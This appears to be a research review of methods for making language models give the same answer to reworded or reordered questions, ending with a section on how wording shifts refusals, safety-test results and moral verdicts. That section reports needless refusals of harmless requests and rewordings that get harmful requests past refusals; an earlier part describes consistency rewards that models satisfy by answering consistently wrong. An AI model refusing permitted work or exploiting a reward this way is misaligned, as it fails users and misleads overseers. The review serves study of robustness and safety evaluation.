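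The method also doesn't train on paraphrases, and Yao and colleagues don't test it on them. They leave paraphrasing for future work because of its complexity. Training on reordered facts may not help with paraphrases, because models seem to process the two kinds of change differently. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that models look up stated facts by their order of mention. This order changes when the facts are rearranged, but not when a sentence is rewritten in the passive.

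The template sentences contain no pronouns and no sequence of events, so they keep their meaning in any order. Reordering a story can change its meaning, as the popcorn example shows, and the paper reports no tests of MEND-trained models on stories like that. The models are also very small by late-2026 standards. A stronger model that already handles reordered facts well would have much less to gain.

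Even with templates, the improvement isn't always in invariance. Yao and colleagues ran a second set of tests on iGSM, a generator of school-style maths problems with more complex graphs.

| Method | Solution order | Random order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.0% | 71.0% | 72.1% |
| SCoP with four versions | 78.9% | 76.6% | 79.6% |
| MEND | 84.1% | 82.8% | 84.4% |

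Order made almost no difference to the ordinary model, perhaps because its training questions were not all in solution order. MEND still raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points. That is a useful gain, but there was little order sensitivity to remove. It may come from the larger number of training examples or from practice with irrelevant facts, and the table has no varied-solutions model to help separate these explanations. (The paper also gives the model's size as 1 billion parameters in one place and 3 billion in another.)

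The answer key may contain errors too. In the paper's only worked arithmetic example, 7 − 1 is given as −6, so the final answer is 12,348 instead of −12,348. This could be a misprint, but if the generator regularly makes such errors, some training solutions and test answers are wrong.

### An independent test of shuffling

No direct replication of MEND seems to have appeared. The closest independent work is *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned three models on about 1,000 problems from each of three logic benchmarks, with and without one shuffled copy of each problem. The models had to output only whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The table gives average accuracy on the original order and on a shuffled one.

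| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning: original → shuffled | With shuffled copies: original → shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.9% → 61.8% | 70.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.9% → 52.9% | 63.1% → 62.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% → 44.5% | 58.7% → 58.4% |

As with iGSM, shuffled copies improved accuracy by similar amounts on both orders, and the gap between the two was small to begin with. Longer training doesn't fully explain the gain, which remained when He and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps. Part of Mistral's gain came from recovering accuracy lost in ordinary fine-tuning, which had left it slightly worse than no fine-tuning.

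More shuffling can lower accuracy. On one benchmark, accuracy on problems in their original order rose from 77.3% with one shuffled copy per problem to 83.5% with three, then fell to 77.7% with five. He and colleagues trained models on worked solutions with the steps in various valid orders. When they also shuffled the premises, accuracy fell in 15 of 18 comparisons. MEND may avoid this problem because it shuffles the facts but keeps the solution in a single order.

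Some of these differences may be due to chance. When He and colleagues varied how far the shuffled copies departed from the original order, Llama 3 8B scored 75.9%, 64.3% and 74.8% at three neighbouring settings. The dip has no obvious cause, so results can apparently vary by ten points between training runs. The overall benefit is less likely to be due to chance, because it appeared for all three models on all three benchmarks.

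### Groups and looser symmetries

Symmetries usually form what mathematicians call a *group*, and reorderings are an example. One reordering followed by another is also a reordering, leaving everything in place counts as a reordering, and every reordering can be undone by a reordering. Priya's three facts have 3! = 6 possible orders, and the five facts in the padded version have 5! = 120.

MEND's general definition of symmetry requires much less. The condition *f*(*q*₁) = *f*(*q*₂) gives only an *equivalence relation*, which divides questions into classes, and any map *f* would produce one. Adding a fact is not a group operation on its own, because adding more facts can't undo it. Paraphrasing isn't even a definite operation, since one question has countless paraphrases and a rewording that works for one sentence may make no sense for another. (Mathematicians could still define a group consisting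 of every rearrangement of the set of all questions that keeps each question in its class, but nobody could list its members or use it to generate training data.)

A program can reorder self-contained facts in any way without changing their meaning, whereas a paraphrase has to be written and then checked to make sure it preserves the meaning. When the changes to an input form a group, researchers can also design a network whose output stays the same under all of them, as Zaheer and colleagues did for sets.

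### Changing the network instead of the data

Yao and colleagues didn't change the model's architecture because they feared that doing so would harm its performance. Other researchers have successfully changed model architectures for multiple-choice questions, where the order of the options shouldn't matter.

Language models get information about order from each token's position number and from the causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) changes both. Every answer option starts from the same position number, and the mask hides the options from one another. Text after the options can still use all of them. The paper proves that, with these changes, the output is the same for every order of the options. The method needs no further training.

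The method lowered accuracy somewhat. For most models, accuracy stayed within the range that the normal model scored across different orders, but on MMLU, Llama 3 did as badly as with its worst order. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three causes: less computation, less information available while processing each option, and an input format the model has never seen. Training can address the third. Brown and McIlroy (*Order Independence With Finetuning*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on inputs in this format and more than recovered the lost accuracy, including on two benchmarks outside the training data. This worked only when training also lowered the probabilities of wrong options.

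In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) trained five small models with a similar design. They explain that if the options share position numbers but can still draw on one another, the network can't distinguish someone who finds Paris great and London awful from someone with the opposite view. The mask hides the options from one another, which keeps each adjective with its city. The table shows their results for Llama 3.2 3B, the model used in MEND's main test.

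| Benchmark | Ordinary model, average accuracy | Ordinary model, strict accuracy | Set-LLM, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 86.9% | 81.7% | 88.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 74.2% | 53.1% | 75.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.3% | 74.9% | 83.3% |
| SIQA | 77.5% | 70.4% | 80.3% |

Set-LLM's average and strict accuracy are identical because the order of the options can't affect its answers. It had the same fine-tuning data as the ordinary model and did better on all four benchmarks. So changing a trained model's architecture needn't harm its performance, at least for lists of options.

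A word problem is harder to treat as a set because someone has to mark which sentences can be reordered, and "She buys two tickets" loses its meaning if the network can't connect "she" with Priya. The guarantee also covers only order, while MEND's approach extends to irrelevant facts and could in principle include paraphrases. Ignoring order may be a mistake in a story. *Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026) illustrates this with three reports about a storm and the closure of a port. Each report includes its own time, so a careful reader could restore the sequence, which makes the story about Thomas's lost banknotes a better example.

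Theory gives some support to both approaches. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* found that ordinary networks for molecular data learn rotational symmetry quickly from rotated examples. Within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, imperfect symmetry accounted for only about 2% of their remaining error. But *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur and Hays, 2025) proved that the standard type of language model can't learn to put a shuffled string back in order, however many layers it has, even when the input specifies the shuffle. The causal mask is central to this limit. Adding extra "scratch" tokens to the input makes the task possible, and MEND's worked solutions, which restate the facts in order, may provide similar working space.

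Egressy and Stühmer tested only multiple-choice questions, and Yao and colleagues tested no modified architectures. Both teams used Llama 3.2 3B, so it should be fairly easy to compare the two approaches on the same shuffled problems, but nobody seems to have done so.

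## Which other training methods aim at the same answer for equivalent questions?

MEND works only through its training questions, which Yao and colleagues reorder and pad. Other methods train on paraphrases, pick out the rewordings that cause the most trouble, pull together the model's internal states for two wordings, or reward answers that agree. Some of them need no correct answers, which makes them easy to apply to new questions but also means they can train a model to be consistently wrong. (Developers also use consistency training to stop models from following irrelevant cues, such as a user's stated opinion.)

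*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) traces the idea of training for consistency to *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), by Elazar, Kassner and colleagues. They used a dataset of paraphrases called ParaRel to test consistency, and a custom loss to improve it. A loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, so a loss that counts inconsistency directly trains the model to be more consistent.

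### Training on paraphrases

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to check their answers against a paraphrase. Each training example contained a multiple-choice question and a reworded version. Choi instructed the model to restate the question, write its own paraphrase and verify that it would still choose the same option.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each paraphrased questions from four existing tests. Choi then gave every version to Llama 3.1 8B with the answer options in eight orders, and kept a question only if Llama answered correctly in all eight orders for one or two of its three wordings. This left about 7,200 questions for training and 1,541 for testing.

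Choi measures consistency by taking the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings, averaging it over questions, and putting the result on a logarithmic scale. The table shows this average converted back to percentage points, so a lower number means more consistent answers.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy, before → after | Deviation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
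| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Maths | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Llama improved most, but Choi had selected the questions because the original Llama answered them inconsistently. Almost any further training would change which questions a model answers inconsistently, and so make Llama look more consistent on this set. Mistral and Qwen are a fairer test, and their deviation fell by 0.7 to 2.0 points in three cases and rose in the fourth. The selection may also explain part of Llama's loss of accuracy on maths, since the original model had answered at least one wording of every question perfectly.

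The measure can also make an inaccurate model look steady, because a model that is usually wrong has few right answers to lose. Before training, Mistral got only a third of the maths questions right but looked much steadier than Llama, which got nearly three-quarters right.

*LLM Reasoning Engine* (Chen and Lin, 2025) used paraphrases simply as extra training data. GPT-4 reworded maths questions and checked that each new question still matched its answer. The training also included putting shuffled solution steps back in order and spotting steps with a planted error.

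Adding the paraphrases to those exercises raised accuracy in 14 of 16 combinations of model and test. Across all 16, accuracy rose by an average of 1.9 points. Mistral 7B rose from 62.9% to 65.8% on grade-school problems, but Llama 2 7B fell from 38.7% to 33.0% on a harder set. Chen and Lin measured only accuracy, so their models may have improved because they had more training data, without becoming less sensitive to wording.

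### Choosing the rewordings that do damage

Many paraphrases are useless for training a model because it already handles them. *Learning Rewrite-Invariant Reasoning with Targeted Alternation Training* (Arraf, Guy and Radinsky, ICML 2026) looks for the ones that cause errors in a particular model's reasoning.

For each question, the model writes two solutions to the original and two to each of five rewrites. A program splits these 12 solutions into steps, labels each step with its operation and variables, and merges equivalent steps into a graph. For Priya's problem, the graph might contain two paths:

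- train £12 → bus 12 − 5 = £7 → total £31
- train £12 → bus £5 → total £29

A step is *recoverable* if at least one path leads from it to a right answer. Here "train £12" is recoverable but "bus £5" is not, so moving from one to the other crosses what Arraf and colleagues call the *solution boundary*. A second, smaller network learns which kinds of crossing a model tends to repeat. The method then trains the model on preference pairs built around those crossings.

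"Irrecoverable" only means that none of the 12 sampled solutions recovered. A thirteenth might have written "bus £5", noticed the mistake and reached £31.

| Model | Big-Math: base / random rewrites / targeted | MMLU-Pro | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 52.7% / 54.6% / 58.1% | 60.1% / 54.5% / 61.8% | 48.1% / 50.0% / 54.4% |
| Phi-4 | 63.4% / 65.0% / 68.2% | 71.1% / 70.8% / 72.3% | 76.8% / 75.0% / 84.2% |
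| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.5% / 62.3% / 65.3% | 71.9% / 69.6% / 72.8% | 67.1% / 69.0% / 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.1% / 70.5% / 74.8% | 76.5% / 77.2% / 78.0% | 85.9% / 86.0% / 91.9% |

Big-Math is a collection of maths problems, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the broad exam MMLU, and DROP is a reading test that involves calculation. Targeted rewrites beat random ones in all 12 comparisons, and random rewrites lowered three models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Arraf and colleagues tested each model only on benchmarks left out of its training, so the gains are not just from practice on similar questions.

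These results show gains in accuracy. The lay summary also says that the models became more consistent under harmless rewrites, but a table of average accuracy can't show whether they did.

The method also works without access to a model's weights, by putting the examples in the prompt. *Learning Rewrite-Invariant Reasoning with Targeted Alternation Training* reports that 200 examples raised GPT-5.2's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, from 35.4% to 38.1%. Some of that gain could come from having 200 examples of any kind in the prompt.

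### Pulling the internal states together

Yadla, in *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training*, works on what happens inside the network. The method, *contrastive consistency tuning*, uses pairs of logically equivalent prompts. A program makes them by applying five logical rules to problems from two existing benchmarks. A rule of this general kind might turn "If it rains, the match is off" into "If the match is on, it isn't raining". In simplified form, training minimises

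loss = error in the answers + *λ* × distance between the two internal states

where *λ* sets how much the distance matters. The bound that Liu and Chu derived suggests why this could help, since two wordings with nearly the same internal state must get nearly the same answer. There is a risk, though. Tao found that more accurate models tended to keep *more* distinct states for different orders of the same facts, so forcing the states together may discard something useful.

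Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method lowered the rate of contradictory answers by 19 to 20 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, while overall accuracy held steady. The models may therefore have become more consistent without getting better at logic. To illustrate, assume that every contradictory pair has one right answer and one wrong one, and that Yadla measured accuracy on the same pairs. If 20 in every 100 pairs become consistent and accuracy doesn't change, then 10 of them must have become right in both versions and 10 wrong in both.

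### Rewarding agreement

Reinforcement learning can reward consistency directly. Most of this work builds on *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers and each one gets a reward. GRPO then converts the rewards into *advantages*:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

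Suppose a model answers Priya's problem twice in each of three wordings. It gets £31 both times in the original wording, but misreads "£5 less" in the other two and gets £29 all four times. A correctness reward is 1 for £31 and 0 for anything else. A consistency reward is the fraction of the four answers to the other two wordings that match the answer being scored. In the table, all six answers form one group, and each reward is followed by its advantage.

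| Wording | Answers | Correctness | Consistency | Both added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £31, £31 | 1 → +1.41 | 0 → −1.41 | 1 → +1.41 |
| Paraphrased | £29, £29 | 0 → −0.71 | 0.5 → +0.71 | 0.5 → −0.71 |
| Reordered | £29, £29 | 0 → −0.71 | 0.5 → +0.71 | 0.5 → −0.71 |

The correctness reward has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so a right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.33)/0.47 = 1.41. The consistency reward produces exactly the opposite advantages, so it trains the model to stop giving the right answer.

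Once all six answers are £29, every consistency reward is 1, which is also the average. Every advantage is therefore zero, and nothing pushes the model back towards £31. The same would happen if the model answered "0" to every question or gave the same empty phrase each time.

### Consistent but wrong

The clearest evidence that this failure happens in practice comes from a simpler kind of training, in which the model answers one wording many times and the majority answer earns the reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was trained this way on competition problems. Its answers came to agree with one another much faster than when it was trained on correct answers, but its accuracy did not improve to match.

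*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a stranger example. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. It received full reward both times because all its attempts gave the same final answer.

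Collapse like this can be hard to reverse. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered each of 64 ten-option questions with a single letter, and agreement training led it to give the same letter for most of them. A bonus for varied answers could prevent this, but in some runs a bonus large enough to do so was too small to reverse a collapse that had already happened.

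A test that compares answers across wordings is somewhat harder for a model to game. If only one wording produces a certain mistake, the answers to the other wordings will differ from it. But a mistake that most wordings produce will still be the majority answer, as £29 is in the example, and a model that always answers 0 gets a perfect score however many paraphrases there are.

### Keeping correct answers in the reward

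The surest defence against consistent wrong answers is to reward correctness. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a correctness reward pooled over a question and three rephrasings. Agreement alone earns no reward, so the model gains nothing by giving the same wrong answer to all four versions.

Pooling also gives the model more to learn from. In the example, both answers to each wording get the same reward, so grouping them by wording would make every advantage zero. Pooling gives the £31 answers an advantage of +1.41 and the others −0.71. For Qwen3-4B before any training, pooling cut the share of questions whose answers all got the same reward by 13.8%.

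The model trained with pooling solved 66.5% of competition maths problems in at least one of 32 tries, compared with 60.8% for ordinary GRPO. Pooling quadruples the number of answers per question, so Le and colleagues also tested ordinary methods with 32 answers per question instead of 8. The pooled method still led by 6.9 points on the 2024 AIME, or about two problems, and by 2.1 points on the 2025 AIME, or less than one problem.

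Success in at least one of 32 tries is weak evidence of invariance, because a model can achieve it while failing nearly every time. It is also a poor measure for GPQA, the set of graduate science questions, where the pooled method raised Qwen3-4B's score from 79.0% to 84.9%. GPQA is multiple choice, so a model guessing at random would almost certainly pick the right option at least once in 32 tries. A higher score may only reflect more varied answers.

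*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* adds correctness to a consistency reward, as in the last column of the example. It studies systems that fetch documents before answering. The documents fetched for different wordings of a question overlapped by only 27% to 52% on average. Answers varied between paraphrases even when the documents were fixed.

The method, PS-GRPO, takes six paraphrases of each question and four answers to each paraphrase. It scores each answer by how many words it shares with answers to the other paraphrases. Comparing each of the 24 answers with every answer to the other paraphrases would take 480 comparisons per question, so the method samples three per answer, or 72 in total. It also calculates advantages separately for each paraphrase, so a paraphrase with identical answers, like those in the example, contributes nothing.

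The researchers tested each part of the reward separately on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-3B, using a language model to judge how often answers to paraphrases of the same question agreed.

| Reward | Exactly right | Judged consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

The untrained model got 42.0% exactly right, so even the consistency reward alone improved accuracy. The paper attributes this to the fact that a correct answer tends to reappear when a question is reworded, while an invented one varies. This explanation is plausible for trivia backed by documents but less safe for hard questions, because a model can give the same wrong answer nearly every time, as Ding found with graduate-level science.

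Training with both rewards raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were exactly right from 56% to 77%, and its judged consistency from 77.8% to 91.3%. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrases is less informative, because that training cut accuracy to 24%. Such a large drop suggests something was wrong with the setup.

### Training without correct answers

Questions that need a paragraph-long answer often have no single right answer to reward, so for these PS-GRPO uses only the consistency reward, with a small penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. On one set of such questions, judged consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and judged accuracy from 74% to 78%. On another, consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. A model trained on either set and tested on the other kept part of the consistency gain.

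The penalty makes collapse less likely but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The paper grants that some answers may become consistent and wrong, but argues that this is better than being inconsistent and wrong. However, an inconsistent model often answers *some* wordings correctly. In the example, a third of the answers were right before training and none would be afterwards. A user who asks twice would also no longer get two different answers as a warning.

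*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority answer to each wording of a question as the answer key for the other. In the example, an answer to the original would need to be £29 to earn a reward, and an answer to the paraphrase would need to be £31. No answer matches its key, so the model learns nothing from this pair, which is much better than learning the wrong answer, £29. If both wordings led to £29, the method would reinforce the mistake. A second version of the method takes the key from an older, slowly updated copy of the model, so that a bad habit the model suddenly picks up isn't immediately rewarded.

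Qwen3-8B scored 81.2% on MATH-500 after training on maths with the swapped keys and no correct answers, compared with 79.8% for plain majority voting and 82.6% for training on correct answers. Its GSM8K score rose from 27.8% to 93.7%, higher than with correct answers. The model had already scored 72.4% on the harder MATH-500 before this training, so much of the GSM8K gain probably came from learning to give answers in the expected form. Its scores on instruction following and MMLU-Pro also rose, by about 5 and 7 points, so the training did no obvious harm elsewhere.

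A different defence is to include questions whose answers *should* change. Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, trained models on true-or-false questions about pictures, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Cropping the picture leaves the answer the same, while mirroring it or swapping the two objects in the question reverses the answer. A model that always answers "true" fails every pair where the answer should reverse. This turns the directional tests of Ribeiro and colleagues into a reward.

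They also pair answers to make them look as inconsistent as possible. The model answers each version eight times, and a program matches answers across the two sets. If a model says "true" four times and "false" four times to both versions, the program can pair every answer with one that contradicts it, and the reward is zero. A model that guesses at random gets about 0.20 on average, compared with 0.50 when the program pairs answers arbitrarily. Replies that the program can't read as true or false get no consistency reward.

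| Training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average accuracy on four tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| Consistency, arbitrary pairs | 74.7% |
| Consistency, least favourable pairs | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | 79.6% |

Most of the gain came from the consistency reward, and the harsher pairing added about two points. Training on one task also improved results on the others by 9.2 points on average, and training on indoor scenes improved results on outdoor ones. When Uscidda and colleagues trained on all four tasks together, consistency alone scored 83.8%, while training on correct answers, 20% of which had been corrupted, scored 82.6%.

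These defences stop constant answers and random guessing, but not systematic error. A model that always confused left with right would answer every mirrored pair consistently and earn the full reward for wrong answers. The method worked here because the models began above chance, so training them to be consistent mostly moved them towards correct answers. The questions also came with pictures and fixed templates, so it is unclear how well the method would carry over to word problems.

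### When the reward measures the wrong thing

A consistency reward also has to measure whether two answers say the same thing. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use *entropy*, which is higher when a text's symbols are more varied:

entropy = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), summing over every symbol *v*

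where *p*(*v*) is the share of the text that symbol *v* makes up. Their reward combines high entropy, which they call helpfulness, with a small difference in entropy between two versions of a prompt. The helpfulness part does discourage empty replies. But "£31" and "£29" each contain three different symbols, so their entropy is identical and the reward treats them as perfectly consistent. "Buy shares, not bonds" and "Buy bonds, not shares" would do just as well.

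The tests used pairs of questions about jobs and investments that differed only in the gender of the person asking. Such questions are equivalent only if gender is irrelevant to the advice, and sometimes it is relevant, as with a scholarship for women. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B had an average entropy of 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women on job questions, and training closed the gap. But the original gap was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), and neither was the one for investments (*p* = 0.16).

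The results for single questions are no more convincing. Before training, 3 of 51 questions showed a gap significant at the 5% level, and 2 did afterwards. Chance alone would produce two or three, so there was probably little inconsistency of this kind to remove.

### How the methods compare

Several of these methods still worked on question sets that were not in their training data. Handling a new *kind* of rewording is harder, and none of the results above come from a test of that, such as training on paraphrases and testing on reordered facts.

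| Method | Needs correct answers? | Tested on unseen kinds of rewording? | Main cost | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating and checking | Yes | No | Two paraphrases per question, probably longer answers | Maths accuracy fell 5 points in one model of three |
| Paraphrased maths questions | Yes | No | GPT-4 writes and checks each paraphrase | Tests cover maths only |
| Targeted alternation training | Yes | New question sets only | 12 sampled solutions per question, plus the graphs | Accuracy rose 1 to 9 points on left-out benchmarks |
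| Contrastive consistency tuning | Yes | Not stated in the abstract | A matching prompt for each example | Overall accuracy unchanged |
| Pooled correctness reward | Yes | New question sets only | 32 answers per question instead of 8 | More science questions solved within 32 tries |
| Word-overlap reward (PS-GRPO) | Optional | New question sets only | 24 answers and 72 comparisons per question | Without correct answers, accuracy rose 9.5 points on trivia (Qwen2.5-3B) and changed by −4 to +4 points on longer answers (Llama 3.1 8B) |
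| Swapped answer keys | No | New question sets only | A rephrasing and a second group of answers | Instruction following and general knowledge improved |
| Reversed questions, least favourable pairs | No | New tasks and scenes only | Two groups of eight answers, with under 1.5% extra time for pairing | Other spatial tasks improved |
| Entropy reward | No | No | Six answers per pair of prompts | Accuracy not measured |

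## Does wording also change refusals, moral judgements and safety test results?

Priya's problem has one right answer in every wording, so training can reward that answer. Requests for advice or for help with something dangerous often have no answer key. A model can help, refuse or take one side of a dilemma, and the wording can affect which it does. A *refusal* is a reply that declines a request, and it is *needless* if the request was harmless.

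### When one bad answer is enough

People can sometimes get around a model's refusal by rewording the request, and someone who wants to do harm can keep trying until a version works. For severe harms, the worst wording therefore matters more than the average. Solving Priya's problem in 99 wordings out of 100 is a good result, but a model that refuses to help with a poisoning at the same rate has still helped once.

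Suppose a model answers a harmful request unsafely in 1% of wordings, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe answer in 100 wordings is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Independence is doubtful, because all 100 wordings ask for the same thing. A model that recognises a request as harmful in one wording will probably recognise it in most others. The same 1% average can come from very different patterns:

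| How the failures are spread | Average failure rate | Requests that fail in at least one of 100 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Every request fails in a random 1% of wordings | 1% | 63% |
| 5% of requests fail in a random fifth of wordings, the rest never | 1% | 5% |
| 1% of requests fail in every wording | 1% | 1% |

A test with one wording per request would show about 1% in all three cases. The average is usually the better measure for needless refusals, since each one wastes some of one user's time and doesn't endanger anyone else.

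### Harmful requests in five wordings

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind SCoP, measured how failures spread in practice. They sent five models 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks, each in its original wording and four rewrites, one of them an ordinary paraphrase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether each reply contained usable harmful content. The last column of the table is calculated from the five separate failure rates.

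| Model | Unsafe, original wording | Unsafe, worst single wording | Unsafe in any of the five | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 58% |

The failures overlapped considerably but not completely. No single rewrite was the most dangerous for every model, and most statistically significant effects were reductions in unsafe answers. The ordinary paraphrase lowered the unsafe rate for four models, by up to 5.1 points, and raised GPT-4o's by 1.6 points. As with maths, the average doesn't show how individual answers changed. Among requests that a model handled safely in the original wording, 6% to 15% got an unsafe answer in at least one rewrite.

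Sampling noise doesn't explain this, at least for the two models that Zhou and colleagues checked. They sent each original request five times to both GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature zero, and no request went from safe to unsafe. Changes in meaning also explain little of it. The judge rated 82% to 94% of the rewrites as keeping the original intent, depending on the kind of rewrite, and excluding the others lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined rate only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

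Grading errors are harder to rule out. GPT-4o re-graded 250 of the replies and disagreed with Claude about the safety of roughly 5% of them. Because a request counts as a failure if any of its five replies is judged unsafe, each extra reply adds another chance of a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, the four rewrites could raise the combined failure rate by as much as four percentage points.

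Safety test results also depend on the grader's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet to grade six models with twelve versions of the grading prompt. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure or framing moved a model's score by 10.8 points on average. Messing found that such rewording affects judges differently, so a benchmark with only one judge reflects the full effect on that judge.

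### Needless refusals

Rewording can make models refuse harmless requests as well as answer harmful ones. Zhou and colleagues applied the same rewrites to 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. The share of prompts that a model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one rewrite ranged from 6% for both GPT models to 18% for DeepSeek-V3. Chance may explain some of these refusals, because the repeated runs covered only harmful requests.

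Wording can make a much larger difference to ordinary requests for recommendations. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) reports refusal rates of 31% for doctors and 40% for nursing homes, averaged over several wordings. The refusal rate was zero when the prompt asked for a list, but between 64% and 84% when it asked for advice or whom to trust. No wording of the restaurant requests led to a refusal.

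These prompts have similar purposes but aren't quite paraphrases. A list of nursing homes requires only names, while saying which one to trust requires a judgement about quality that a model may have no evidence for. Someone choosing a home for a parent would still find the difference arbitrary, especially if the list came with the same information.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models also generally refused more often when the prompt didn't force them to choose an answer. On a task about offensive language, the refusal rates with such prompts were 74% for Llama 2 13B, 55% for Llama 3 8B and 40% for Gemma 2 9B. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt made little or no difference. These are older open models, and the sensitive subject probably triggered many of the refusals.

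### Moral verdicts

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each post and eleven altered versions of it, giving 129,156 verdicts on the altered versions. A verdict could blame the narrator, the other party, both or nobody. In a smaller experiment with 100 unaltered posts, the researchers changed only how they asked for the verdict.

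| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| One sentence removed, or a trivial detail changed or added | 7.5% |
| A hint added about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| The story retold from another point of view or for a general audience | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

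(The *system prompt* holds a developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's message.)

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits did no more than chance, because the models disagreed with themselves in 8.3% of cases when they judged the same post three times. But the two figures measure different things. The 8.3% counts any disagreement among three runs, while a flip compares one new verdict with the most common of the three. If the model is choosing between two verdicts at random, the chance of a flip is only about one to two thirds of the chance of a disagreement. Chance would then produce flips in roughly 3% to 6% of cases, so small edits probably had a modest effect. GPT-4.1 shows it most clearly, with 7.3% of verdicts flipped and only 3.9% self-disagreement.

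Retelling the story had a much larger effect, especially in the third person, where 27.3% of verdicts flipped. The events were the same, and two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and found that all of them kept the core conflict. But a reader may reasonably discount a first-person account as one side of the story and take a third-person account as neutral. It would help to know how often people change their verdicts after reading the same retellings. The paper also says in one place that the models' instructions were identical and in another that they were tailored to each format. If they were tailored, the instructions may account for some of the 24.3%.

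Moving identical instructions to the system prompt adds no facts about the conflict, so this result is harder to defend as good judgement. Removing the instructions changed the task more. Models then blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when asked for a verdict first, and often gave practical advice without blaming anyone. Some of the 55% comes from the difficulty of classifying these free-form replies, since two human annotators agreed on the category for only 66% of a sample. Long reasoning didn't remove the problem, as the flip rate across four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, was 19.4%.

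The form of a yes-or-no question can also affect a model's moral advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models showed a systematic yes–no bias that people don't share, and preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. A model that leans towards "no" might answer no to both "Should I tell my friend?" and "Should I keep quiet?", giving the user contradictory advice.

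### Existing policies and new ones

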